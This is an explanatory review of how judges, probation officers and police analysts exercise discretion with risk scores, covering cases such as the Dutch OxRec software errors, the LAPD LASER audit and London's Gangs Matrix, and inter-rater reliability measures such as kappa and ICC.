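# Discretion and inconsistency of human decision-makers who use risk scores and algorithmic recommendations

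## What does a person decide when a tool supplies a risk score?

A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, such as rearrest, a missed court date or a return to hospital. Courts, probation services, child welfare offices, hospitals and immigration agencies use these scores when they decide what to do about someone. The arithmetic is often simple. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American tool for people awaiting trial, adds up points for nine factors. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, the tool's designers appear to have set the points by rounding the results of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers. The reviewers found only one criminal justice tool in use that relies on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

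In most of these settings, a member of staff still makes the decision. Staff have discretion, meaning the authority to choose among permitted actions, including rejecting the tool's advice. Their judgement also shapes the score itself, before anyone accepts or rejects it.

### One case from arrest to decision

In an invented example, a county scores people after arrest to help a judge decide who may go home before trial. Police have arrested Ruben, who is 23, for taking a bicycle from outside a station. A pretrial officer, a court employee who interviews people before their first hearing, fills in the county's scoring sheet.

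| Question | Points if yes | What the officer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25? | 2 | Yes |
| Convicted before? | 1 | Yes, of shoplifting |
| Another charge pending? | 1 | No |
| Missed a hearing in the last two years? | 2 | One, while he was in hospital |
| No fixed address? | 1 | Four months on his sister's sofa |
| No job? | 1 | Two shifts a week, cash in hand |

The officer counts the missed hearing, because it is in the court's records, and gives Ruben the benefit of the doubt on the address and the job. Ruben's total is 5 points. A score of 5 means that, in earlier years, 30 of every 100 people the county released with that score missed a hearing or were arrested again.

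The county has set its cut-off, the score at which the recommended action changes, at 4. The sheet recommends release for people who score below 4 and detention for everyone else, including Ruben. The score is an estimate of Ruben's chance of missing a hearing, and the recommendation is an action the county has chosen to attach to that score. If the county moved the cut-off to 6, Ruben's chance of missing a hearing would stay the same.

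At the hearing, Ruben's sister shows the judge a discharge letter from the hospital and promises to drive her brother to court. The judge lets him go home and picks "family support" from a list of reasons on the screen. This is an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and it is lenient because it is less severe than the recommendation. Jailing somebody when the tool recommended release would be a harsh override.

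### Five points at which judgement enters

People decide whom to score. Agencies write selection criteria, which set who is scored, what counts towards the score, and which scores lead to action. Suppose the county's rules cover everyone arrested for theft. The arresting officer could have written Ruben up for "unauthorised use" of a bicycle instead, and Ruben would then have had no score sheet. A busy pretrial officer may also skip people who will obviously be released, leaving them out of the records the county later uses to check whether its sheet works.

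Officers have more discretion in coding the inputs than is apparent from the sheet. Three of Ruben's answers are arguable. An officer who excused the hearing he missed because of his hospital stay would give him 3 points and a recommendation of release, while one who counted everything against him would give him 7. Officers can also use coding in place of an override. An officer who thinks Ruben should go home can excuse the missed hearing, score him 3, and leave no record of disagreeing with the tool.

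A judge has to interpret the tool's output, which may describe the same person as "5 out of 8", "high risk" or "30 in 100", though the last makes it easier to see that 70 in 100 returned to court without trouble. OxRec, a tool that the Dutch probation service built into its advice to prosecutors and courts, uses thirteen personal characteristics to produce both a probability of reoffending and a label of low, medium or high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that data cannot determine where "high" should begin. Lowering the threshold means the agency misses fewer people who will reoffend but wrongly flags more who would not. A judge may accept the estimated probability and still disagree with the trade-off used to set the label.

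A person who receives a risk score still has to decide what to do about the risk. A sentencing judge, for example, also weighs what punishment the crime deserves and whether that punishment will deter others. A judge who overrides the tool may therefore think the risk is lower than the score indicates, or may agree with the score but think the risk does not justify prison. A table of override rates does not distinguish between these reasons.

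Much the same happens outside the courts. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) describes caseworkers who allocate scarce housing to homeless families. The official rule puts the most vulnerable household first, but the agency often judges its staff by how many households stay housed. The neediest household is not always the one that would gain most, and caseworkers use overrides to handle cases where the two differ. Pokharel and colleagues argue that caseworkers face the same trade-off whether the advice comes from a paper questionnaire or an algorithm. If so, decades of evidence about simple points sheets is also relevant to the newer tools.

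The last step is to record the reason for the override. In Ruben's case, the recorded reason, "family support", was true, but the file no longer contains the hospital letter. A supervisor who reviews the year's overrides will see that this judge trusts sisters to provide support, but not that the score sheet counts a hospital stay as a failure to appear, which is the one problem the county could fix.

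### Bias and noise, reliability and validity

Suppose ten officers score Ruben separately, and the county later rules that the right answer was 5. If all ten had given him 7, they would share a bias, which is error that leans in one direction on average. If five had given him 3 and the other five 7, the average would be right, but every officer's score would be wrong. This is called noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. Noise has several components, which researchers measure separately. An agency that looks only at averages will miss it, even though it determines whether Ruben sleeps at home. The variation has to be unwanted, so two judges who reach different decisions because only one of them has seen the hospital letter are not producing noise.

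Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same score, and there are standard ways to measure it. Validity is how well a score predicts the outcome it is meant to predict. A score can be reliable without being valid. For example, assessors would agree closely on a score based on height, but it wouldn't predict the outcome. It is harder for a score to be valid without being reliable. If the same person can score 3 or 7 depending on the assessor, at least one of those scores is a poor forecast, so low reliability reduces validity.

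The validity of real tools is moderate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments. Given one randomly chosen person who went on to have the bad outcome and one who did not, the tools ranked the pair correctly between 64 and 73 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance alone. These figures also rest on incomplete records, because outcomes are visible only for some people, such as those released and not those detained. Researchers call this problem selective labels. If the judge had jailed Ruben, nobody could have found out whether he would have come back.

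### Where the debate comes from

The argument over whether formulas or experts predict better is older than computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from three Illinois prisons. For each person, Burgess counted the factors, out of 21, that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of the cases undecided, while the count covered everyone.

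The American psychologist Paul Meehl turned this into a general question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions a person makes by combining the facts in their head ("clinical") with those made by a fixed rule ("statistical"). Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two, and in every one the rule did at least as well. Four decades later Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies. The rule was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinicians did better in 8, which had nothing obvious in common. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, but the extra information rarely helped them.

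An early study shows how much human judgement a formula can contain. In 1941, Wittman predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings. Some were fairly factual, such as how long the illness had lasted, and others were pure interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Among patients who did not improve, the scale was right for 85 per cent and the psychiatric staff for 49 per cent. So a formula can do well even with subjective inputs, though its success still depended on the people who made the ratings.

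Meehl did allow for exceptions, and his example has become the standard one. An equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the equation. The broken leg is private information, meaning something the human decision-maker can see and the tool cannot. It is also an unusually clear case, because the fracture is a plain fact with an almost certain effect, and it is too rare for anyone to have put it in the equation. Ruben's hospital letter is fairly similar to the broken leg. His sister's promise is less similar, and a judge's sense that he seems sorry is even less so.

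Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what reaches a judge into three groups: recorded facts that the tool also uses, other facts that bear on the case, and cues that carry little or no information, such as demeanour or the judge's own tiredness. The debate is hard mainly because a judge who is open to the second group is also open to the third, and the two may feel alike to the judge.

Grove and Meehl argued that telling professionals to use both a formula and their own judgment dodges the question. The facts about an applicant or prisoner have to be combined somehow, and when the formula and the expert disagree, one has to give way. This is a fair point about prediction, but their 136 studies compared a formula with an expert's own forecast. They do not show what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and still makes the decision, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat as a separate question.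 It matters because judges who routinely disregard an accurate tool will decide much as they did before.

The debate's other root is in political science. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as teachers, police officers, social workers and judges. Legislatures and senior officials set the benefits and the categories of eligibility, but these workers must apply the categories, which can be loose. In Lipsky's prison example, guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which left each guard to decide what counted as a dirty look.

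Lipsky attributed this to workload rather than bad character. Many such workers arrive wanting to serve, but their caseloads are far too large for individual attention, so they invent routines to get through the day. These routines and decisions, he argued, "effectively become the public policies they carry out". In this view, a county's detention policy is what its officers and judges routinely do with a risk score, so adopting the score does not by itself settle the policy.

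### Two hopes that pull apart

Lipsky also doubted that society would hand decisions about people over to machines and fixed formats, and so far most agencies have kept their tools advisory. They do so partly because these decisions depend on more than risk. Dutch probation officers also consider the offence, the criminal record and the person's circumstances, and then a judge decides. Professionals may also know relevant facts that the tool lacks, since no list of thirteen characteristics can cover them all. Some legal systems require human oversight, and agencies want a person to be answerable for the result. Reclassering Nederland's *Netherlands probation service*, an entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, describes decision making as "always resting with the professional".

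Agencies that make risk scores advisory hope that the tool will make officers more consistent, by giving them all the same starting point and limiting their reliance on gut feeling, and that officers will correct the tool when it is wrong. Both hopes are reasonable, but they conflict. As staff follow the score more closely, their decisions become more alike but also repeat more of its errors, and departing from it more freely brings back the differences between them. Both hopes can be met only if staff depart from the score in the right cases and follow it in the rest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the ideal, with person and machine covering each other's blind spots, and conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

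Probation officers in the Netherlands had to compare their own risk estimate with OxRec's, then either adopt the tool's estimate or give reasons for departing from it. The probation service says its algorithms are not decisive and act as a kind of "mirror" for the officer, according to a letter from the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2026). The service used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, according to *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), a press release from the Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid.

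The inspectorate's full report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), found that the software had contained errors since the service introduced the tool in 2018. It applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and vice versa, and gave drug problems too little weight. Using computer simulations, the inspectors estimated that about 21 per cent of cases would have been in a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the software had been correct. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors arose in the local software and that the original developers had no part in it.

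Nobody noticed the errors for years, which is understandable. Most of the simulated errors were small. When the software underestimated the risk of general reoffending, it did so by about five percentage points on average, and an officer looking at one client cannot tell that 34 per cent should have been 39. Officers also often do not find out whether their former clients reoffend, and the service had wanted the algorithm partly to make up for that missing feedback. The service's training did not help, since an internal podcast told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

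The inspectors did not examine how far officers and judges followed the faulty scores. Officers may well have overridden many bad estimates in individual cases for their own reasons, but they did not discover that the tool was broken, even though they had full authority to disagree with it. Someone can find this kind of error by comparing the program with the published formula or by checking a few thousand predictions against what happened, but the inspectorate found that the probation service had no clear arrangements for validating or maintaining its algorithms.

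## What happens when each office applies the selection criteria in its own way?

Dutch probation officers all used the same software, so its faults affected every office. The Los Angeles police had a scoring rule simple enough to work out by hand, but their stations applied it in different ways. From 2011 to 2018 they used it to pick out "Chronic Offenders", the people they thought most active in gun and gang violence. The list was half of Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), and the other half was sending patrols to places with a lot of gun crime. The name came from a comparison with laser surgery, because the police meant to remove violent people from a neighbourhood with little harm to everyone else.

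The programme began in September 2011 in Newton, one of the city's 21 police districts, or "Areas". By 2018 it had spread to 16 Areas. That summer the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, ordered an audit. The commission's Office of the Inspector General published the results in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

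### From a police report to a list of twelve

Analysts in each Area read the daily arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in after they stop and question someone. They picked out the people who seemed to be involved in violence, looked up their histories and gave them points. The department changed two of the five criteria in 2017.

| Criterion | Points in 2011 | Points from 2017 |
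|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| Parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any earlier arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on the record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality" police contacts in the last two years | 1 each | 1 each |

The 12 people with the most points went on the Area's list. An analyst made a bulletin for each of them with a photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history, which officers could read at roll call or in their cars. The Area's commanding officer approved the list and chose who would follow up. The department suggested sending letters, checking for outstanding warrants, checking parole conditions and visiting the person's home.

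Under the 2011 rule, someone with a single old robbery got the same 5 points for violence as someone with six recent ones. The 2017 rule scored them differently. It also gave each analyst's judgement more influence, because the analyst now had to decide whether each arrest was violent, and each decision could change the score by 5 points.

A quiet Area had to name 12 people just as a violent one did, so the cut-off was a rank rather than a score. A total too low for the list in one Area could be high enough in another, even if every analyst in the city counted the same way.

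### One file, two totals

Analysts had little guidance on how to count consistently. The department could give the auditors only two documents on how to run the programme, and neither defined the main terms. An analyst could limit "violent crime" to homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, the four offences classed as the most serious kind in American crime statistics, or could include lesser assaults. Analysts also had no rule for whether possessing a gun counted as using one, what evidence made someone a gang member, or whether an arrest counted if prosecutors had rejected the case. Staff told the auditors that a "quality" contact was a field interview in which a gun came up. The department's own checklist for analysts, *Chronic Offenders* (2017), does not include that definition and notes only that contacts are "primarily" field interviews.

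Suppose two analysts score an invented man, Curtis, under the 2017 rule. Everything in his file dates from the last two years.

| What the file holds | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| He is on probation | 5 | 5 |
| An arrest for robbery | 5 | 5 |
| An arrest after a shoving match outside a bar, which prosecutors declined to pursue | 0 | 5 |
| An arrest for keeping a pistol in his glovebox | 0 | 5 |
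| Four field interview cards, one of which mentions a gun | 1 | 4 |
| An officer's note that he was standing with two gang members | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **11** | **29** |

Both analysts have followed the instructions. In the department's real database, 11 points would have put Curtis in the lower half and 29 in the upper half. Under the old rule, the two analysts' totals would have been closer, at 16 and 24, because it gave 5 points for any arrest with a handgun, which Curtis plainly has, and 5 for violence however many arrests there were.

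An analyst who reads every file broadly will raise other people's totals too, so Curtis might keep his place in the ranking. But a broad reading adds most to people with many minor arrests and police stops, so it changes who makes the top 12. It also makes totals from different Areas impossible to compare. The auditors did not have two analysts score the same file, so it is unknown how often real analysts disagreed this much.

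Police could influence the contacts criterion more than any other. In the checklist, the department suggested that officers who saw a Chronic Offender "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go". If every interview card earned a point, being on the list could raise a person's score and help keep them there. This would happen much less often if only cards that mentioned a gun counted. The strength of the feedback therefore depended on a word that nobody had defined. The Inspector General found several people with between 20 and 45 recorded contacts, and 45 contacts are worth as many points as nine arrests for violent crime. A letter from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020), a campaign group, also refers to a scandal over officers who had falsified cards.

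### What eight Areas did with the rule

The auditors visited eight Areas that had used the programme for more than two years. Five of them chose Chronic Offenders based on informal, often verbal, referrals from officers in the field. Three Areas calculated the points afterwards so that they could enter these people in the database, so the score had no influence on the decision. Two Areas did not use the points at all.

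Three Areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime, although the programme existed to reduce violence. Two searched all arrests in the Area, while others began with crime reports. Each Area had drifted from the rule on its own. Headquarters had not rewritten it, whereas officials did rewrite the rule in the US immigration agency's detention tool. Gaps in training probably contributed to the drift. Specialists visited when an Area joined, but a new coordinator might learn the job only from their predecessor.

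Areas varied just as much in how they treated the people on the list. Four Areas sent them letters and four did not. Two Areas did nothing further about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact them every day. Two made no bulletins, and three put all their Chronic Offenders on one sheet.

The department's database held 637 people when staff stopped adding to it in August 2018, with totals from 0 to 101 points. The Inspector General thought 112 people had zero points probably because some Areas had skipped the scoring, so a zero does not mean that a person had a clean history. The database broke down points by category for only 255 people. Of these, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

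These figures fit poorly with the programme's aim of targeting the most violent people in the city, but they don't prove that analysts broke the rule. A man with no violent arrests could collect 10 points for gang membership and probation and another 15 for contacts, which may have been enough for him to be selected in an Area that needed 12 names.

The auditors also checked 101 active cases in detail, taking the highest and lowest scorers from each Area. Among them were people already in custody, people arrested only for non-violent crimes, and people whose points were missing, too high or too low. Because the auditors chose extreme cases, their sample cannot be used to estimate the error rate for the whole list. The database also listed Chronic Offenders for five Areas that had not yet joined the programme.

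### Why nobody could tell whether it worked

To evaluate a programme, a researcher has to know who received it, what they received and what effect it was meant to have. Here all three varied between Areas. An Area that listed car thieves might well have reduced car theft, but a comparison of violent crime rates would not have shown this. An average of the Areas that did nothing and the one that sought daily contact would not accurately describe either.

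Even the meaning of success was unclear. The programme began as a way to arrest and remove violent people, but later documents leaned towards deterring them, and some Areas seemed to use the list only to keep track of people. An arrest counts as a success if the aim is removal but as a failure if the aim is deterrence.

Differences between offices can help researchers if someone records them. Four Areas sent letters and four did not, but this allowed only a rough comparison, because the Areas had chosen their practices to suit local conditions and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The records also contained too little detail. Staff marked people as active or inactive with an undated tick-box, so the auditors could not work out how long anyone had been on the list. For about half of the 2,250 updates staff had logged, the auditors could not tell whether the programme had prompted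 the activity or an officer had noted an arrest that would have happened anyway.

The evidence in the programme's favour came from its first months in Newton. The consultancy that helped design LASER reported that homicides there fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012 and credited LASER. A 2013 study by Uchida and Swatt compared districts that received different parts of the programme. Those that received only the Chronic Offender component had 2 per cent less gun crime, a difference small enough to be chance, according to *Individuals*, an entry in the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, a catalogue of policing research. Gun crime fell significantly in districts that also received the location-based work. The Chronic Offender list may have helped there, but the study could not separate its effect from that of the patrols. The Inspector General knew of no later study in Newton or anywhere else. By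 2018 the department was running the programme in 16 Areas, although the results supporting it came only from Newton. Newton gave the auditors four bulletins and told them that it had not distributed any of these to its officers.

### Good reasons and weaker safeguards

Staff in the Areas could usually explain what they had done, and the Inspector General found their reasons "compelling" in many cases. Headquarters had offered LASER as part of a toolkit for reducing crime, and the Areas used the parts that suited their own problems. The auditors acknowledged that some adaptations might work better than the original, and that a focus on property crime could make sense in a particular Area. Some Areas appeared to have stopped handing out bulletins because residents objected to them. The analysts impressed the auditors with how carefully they followed local crime. This looks like Lipsky's account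 of front-line workers, who make policy through their routines, though the Areas seem to have adapted LASER more because of local knowledge than because of overwork.

The criteria also protected the people being scored. The police could justify intruding on someone's life if that person posed a serious risk of violence. That justification is weaker for a man with two arrests for theft, and an Area that widened the list to include him had nobody above it checking whether the intrusion was still proportionate. An informal referral could also put someone on the list with no written record of why, so a reviewer could not have told whether the officer who recommended the name had excellent private information or only a grudge.

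Local changes to the bulletins also removed a warning, approved by the city's lawyers, that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone was not grounds for a stop or an arrest. Of the 16 Areas that gave the auditors bulletins, nine used the approved format. One Area's bulletins advised officers to stop the person, or in later versions to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so", without making clear that a stop needs its own legal basis.

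The auditors could trace only limited harm to the programme. Officers usually failed to find the people on the list when they looked for them, and only one complaint and one minor use of force appeared to be connected with the programme. Given the state of the records, these are minimum figures. People in the Areas that sent no letters may never have learned that they were on a list, which would have given them little chance to complain.

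### How the programme ended

The department stopped issuing the lists in August 2018, during a public outcry, but the public learned this only when the audit came out the following March. By then the department was drafting a narrower version with tighter selection, a right of appeal and central oversight. It never introduced that version under the LASER name. In a memo of 5 April 2019, the police chief, Michel Moore, ended the bulletins and said officers would go back to tracking parolees and people recently out of jail, as Courthouse News reported in *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Five days later the department scrapped the rest of LASER. Its spokesman said of the data, "It was inconsistent. We're pulling back", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019).

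Moore still said that the department's data programmes had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years. Because each Area ran its own version of the Chronic Offender list, neither Moore nor the critics could show what the list had contributed.

### London's gang list

London's Metropolitan Police had a similar problem with the Gangs Violence Matrix, a database of alleged gang members started in 2012. It gave each person a score and a red, amber or green label. On paper, its entry rule was stricter than the one in Los Angeles, because the force published a definition of a gang and required reliable intelligence from more than one source before adding anyone.

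Each of the 32 boroughs kept its own Gangs Matrix, and the Metropolitan Police combined them. In 2018 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforces British data protection law, found that the operating model was unclear and that some boroughs applied it well and others badly. Local Government Lawyer, a legal news site, reported that some boroughs kept informal lists of people they had removed, and went on monitoring them after intelligence showed they were no longer active gang members. The force had also lacked effective central oversight of the data for several years. Denham wrote in *Information Commissioner's investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service's Gangs Matrix concludes* (2018) that the boroughs' use of the database broke the Met's own rules as well as the law. She added that people on it could lose access to services, because the police shared it with councils,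 housing associations and education authorities.

Denham ordered the police to change how they used the database, though she did not object to their having one. They had to explain more clearly what makes someone a gang member and what intelligence is needed to show it, among other changes. The regulator accepted that the force had complied after the force removed 374 people, Local Government Lawyer reported. But in 2022, facing a court case brought by the human rights group Liberty, the force removed more than 1,100 people and promised a complete redesign, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police removes nearly two thirds of people from Gangs Matrix*. It abandoned the matrix in February 2024.

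Its replacement, the Violence Harm Assessment, selects people for a limited time by scoring offences. Ffrench and Whitfield call this more systematic. They also report that 67 per cent of the people on the new list are Black, and that the force has been unable to explain why. Ffrench founded one of the groups that took the police to court over the old list.

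## Do two assessors give the same person the same score?

Researchers have tested other tools by having two assessors score the same file, which the auditors in Los Angeles did not do. Some of those tools had longer manuals and better training. The assessors' scores agreed very closely on a few tools, but on others a person's score depended almost as much on who filled in the form as on the person being assessed.

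### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure inter-rater reliability is to count how often two assessors agree. But two people who handed out labels at random would also agree some of the time. The American psychologist Jacob Cohen devised a statistic, kappa, that corrects for this. Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 people:

| | Second assessor: high | Second assessor: not high | Total |
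|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: high | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First assessor: not high | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree about 80 people, so their agreement is 0.80. Each of them calls 30 people high risk. If they had dealt out those labels at random, both would have said "high" for 9 people in 100 (0.30 × 0.30) and "not high" for 49 (0.70 × 0.70). Chance alone would therefore have produced agreement of 0.58. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the assessors covered:

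kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These assessors' kappa of 0.52 is well above chance, but when one of them rates somebody high risk, the other agrees only two times in three.

Percent agreement overstates a tool's reliability most when nearly everyone falls in one category. Suppose two assessors rate the same 100 people, and each calls 5 of them high risk, but they choose entirely different people. They still agree about the other 90, so the agency can truthfully report 90 per cent agreement. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero.

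Basic kappa counts a disagreement between low and high risk the same as one between low and moderate, so researchers often use a weighted version that penalises larger gaps more. Kappa also depends on how common each risk category is, which makes it hard to compare kappas from agencies with different clients.

### Agreement on a points total

For numerical scores, researchers normally use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Scores vary partly because people differ and partly because assessors do. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from the people:

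ICC = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance from scoring)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If differences between the people assessed account for a variance of 36 and differences in scoring add 24, the ICC is 36 ÷ 60, or 0.60. An ICC of 1 would mean that a person's score doesn't depend on who fills in the form.

The ICC has several versions, which can give very different values for the same scores. Suppose one officer gives three people 4, 10 and 16 points, and a colleague scores each of them 6 points higher, at 10, 16 and 22. A "consistency" ICC does not count a constant gap as error, so it is a perfect 1.00. An "absolute agreement" ICC counts the gap and is 0.67. With a cut-off of 15, the first officer would recommend detention for one of the three people and the colleague for two.

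The ICC also depends on how much the people being assessed differ from one another. If they all have nearly identical histories, disagreements of a single point can produce a very low ICC. The same disagreements would barely lower it in a group that ranged from first-time shoplifters to career burglars.

### What unreliable scoring does to prediction

Researchers often express validity as a correlation, which for a useful score lies between 0 (no relationship with the outcome) and 1 (a perfect one). If scoring errors are random, unreliable scoring lowers validity by a known amount:

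observed validity = validity under perfect scoring × √reliability

If a tool would have a validity of 0.40 with perfectly reliable scoring, a reliability of 0.60 reduces its validity to 0.40 × √0.60, or about 0.31. The formula uses the square root because validity is a correlation, while reliability is a share of variance, which is in squared units.

The loss looks larger when measured as the share of the variation in outcomes that the score accounts for, which is the square of the correlation. That share falls from 16 per cent to just under 10. If officers disagree about what counts as a job, a county could lose all the accuracy it gained from years of improving its formula.

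The formula covers only random error. If every assessor scored everyone 3 points too high, the correlation would stay at 0.40, because the ranking would be the same, but more people would reach the cut-off. This tool's validity also cannot rise above 0.40, even if assessors agree perfectly.

### Trained researchers and working staff

Many published reliability figures come from studies in which researchers trained the assessors, and these tend to be higher than figures from ordinary practice. The gap is wide for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R. An assessor interviews an offender, reads the file and rates 20 traits, such as glibness and lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity* reports that the ICC for the total ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 in early validation studies and controlled research.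 *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, by Miller, Otto and colleagues, found an ICC of 0.60 in evaluations from real proceedings, in which American states seek to confine sex offenders after their sentences end.

In the same proceedings, the Static-99 had a reliability of 0.78. It estimates the risk of sexual reoffending largely from facts in the file, such as a man's age and earlier convictions, so assessors have less to interpret, but its reliability was still lower than earlier studies had reported. *California Sexually Violent Predator (SVP) Evaluations in the Field* found that evaluators using a revised version, the Static-99R, scored within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. That is close agreement on a scale from −3 to 12, though the remaining scores differed by at least two points.

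Working staff sometimes give scores close to those of trained researchers. In *Field reliability of the SAVRY with juvenile probation officers* (2012), pairs made up of a probation officer and a trained research assistant rated 80 young offenders using a guide to violence risk, and their agreement on the total score was excellent. Because every pair included a researcher, the result doesn't show how well two officers would agree with each other.

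A common way to test a whole workforce is to have everyone score the same written cases. In *Assessing the Inter-Rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised (LSI-R)*, 167 trainees did this with a widely used questionnaire on offenders' records, work, family and drug use. Indiana commissioned a larger test, *A Reliability Study of the Indiana Risk Assessment System* (Manchak, Petrich and Willoughby, 2019), which randomly sampled staff who regularly used one of the state's nine tools. Most of the 546 who took part scored three invented people. All the staff using a given tool had the same information and could consult the manual, so the results probably overstate how well they agree about real clients, whom they have to interview.

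| Indiana tool | Staff who took part | ICC for total score | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community supervision | 264 | 0.89 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Supplemental re-entry | 37 | 0.89 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| Prison intake | 27 | 0.54 | 0.15 to 1.00 |

Manchak and colleagues use a common convention that rates an ICC up to 0.50 as poor, up to 0.75 as moderate, up to 0.90 as good, and above 0.90 as excellent. They mistakenly describe 0.50 as no better than chance, but chance corresponds to an ICC of about zero. The estimates are very uncertain because each tool had only three test cases, and the prison intake tool may have looked worse partly because of the cases the researchers happened to write. Manchak and colleagues also report an ICC of 0.97 for prison intake, but that is the reliability of an average across all the officers. One officer normally assesses each prisoner, so the relevant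 figure is 0.54.

On the community supervision tool, the ICC for criminal history was only 0.31. Manchak and colleagues found this especially worrying because a criminal record is easier to verify than anything else on the form. But on a scale of 0 to 8, the officers' average score was within a point of the correct score for each of the three people. The ICC was probably low in part because the three invented records were similar.

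The re-entry tool had a different weakness. Staff agreed well with one another, but on average they gave one of the invented people, Alex, 5.7 points too few out of a possible 45, mostly on the questions about criminal attitudes. An error of that size could have moved Alex to a lower risk category. Manchak and colleagues call this "reliably wrong", and they could detect it only because they had compared the staff's scores with an answer key. Experience did not seem to help, since for eight of the nine tools they found no significant link between accuracy and either years of practice or the number of assessments a person did each month.

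A small experiment with AI chatbots also measured agreement but not accuracy. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) gave ten invented cases to three criminologists, each with at least eight years' experience, and to three chatbots in their September 2024 versions. All of them rated the risk of violence using a framework of 20 factors, though Farber did not give the chatbots the manual. The ICC was 0.56 for the criminologists and 0.79 for the chatbots. The chatbots' ratings averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists. Because the cases were invented, neither group's ratings could be checked against whether people later offended.

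### Scores that follow the side that pays

In American court cases, experts working for the prosecution have tended to give higher risk scores than experts working for the defence, even when they scored the same offender with the same tool. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, give two possible explanations. Lawyers may choose experts who already favour their side, or experts may start to favour a side once it hires them. Researchers cannot separate the two effects using court records, because nobody assigns experts to sides at random.

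Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to test whether the side that hires an expert affects the expert's scores. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists two days of free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99R if they agreed to do paid consulting later. A few weeks afterwards, 108 of them returned to score what they believed were offenders in a large legal case, for $100 a file. A real lawyer spent about 15 minutes with each expert, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same files. Only four participants guessed that the case was fictional, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

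On each of the three main files, the average PCL-R score was about three points higher among the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution. The largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread of scores). When every prosecution expert was paired with every defence expert, as might happen in a courtroom, the prosecution's expert gave a score more than six points higher in 29 per cent of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large less than 3 per cent of the time. Six points can easily take a person past 30, the usual threshold for a worrying score. The Static-99R scores shifted in the same direction but by less, as expected from a tool that gives assessors less to interpret.

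Because the experts were randomly assigned to sides, lawyers could not have picked sympathetic ones. The experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether prosecution experts scored too high, defence experts too low, or both. The experts worked only from files and had no continuing relationship with the lawyer, so the bias could be stronger in real cases. It did not affect every expert, but those it did affect may not have noticed. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, public employees tended to name private practitioners, and older experts younger ones.

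Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues had two independent assessors rescore 44 offenders from real cases in which both sides had produced a PCL-R score. The two assessors agreed with each other, which suggests that the files contained enough information for a consistent score and that the offenders were not simply hard to score.

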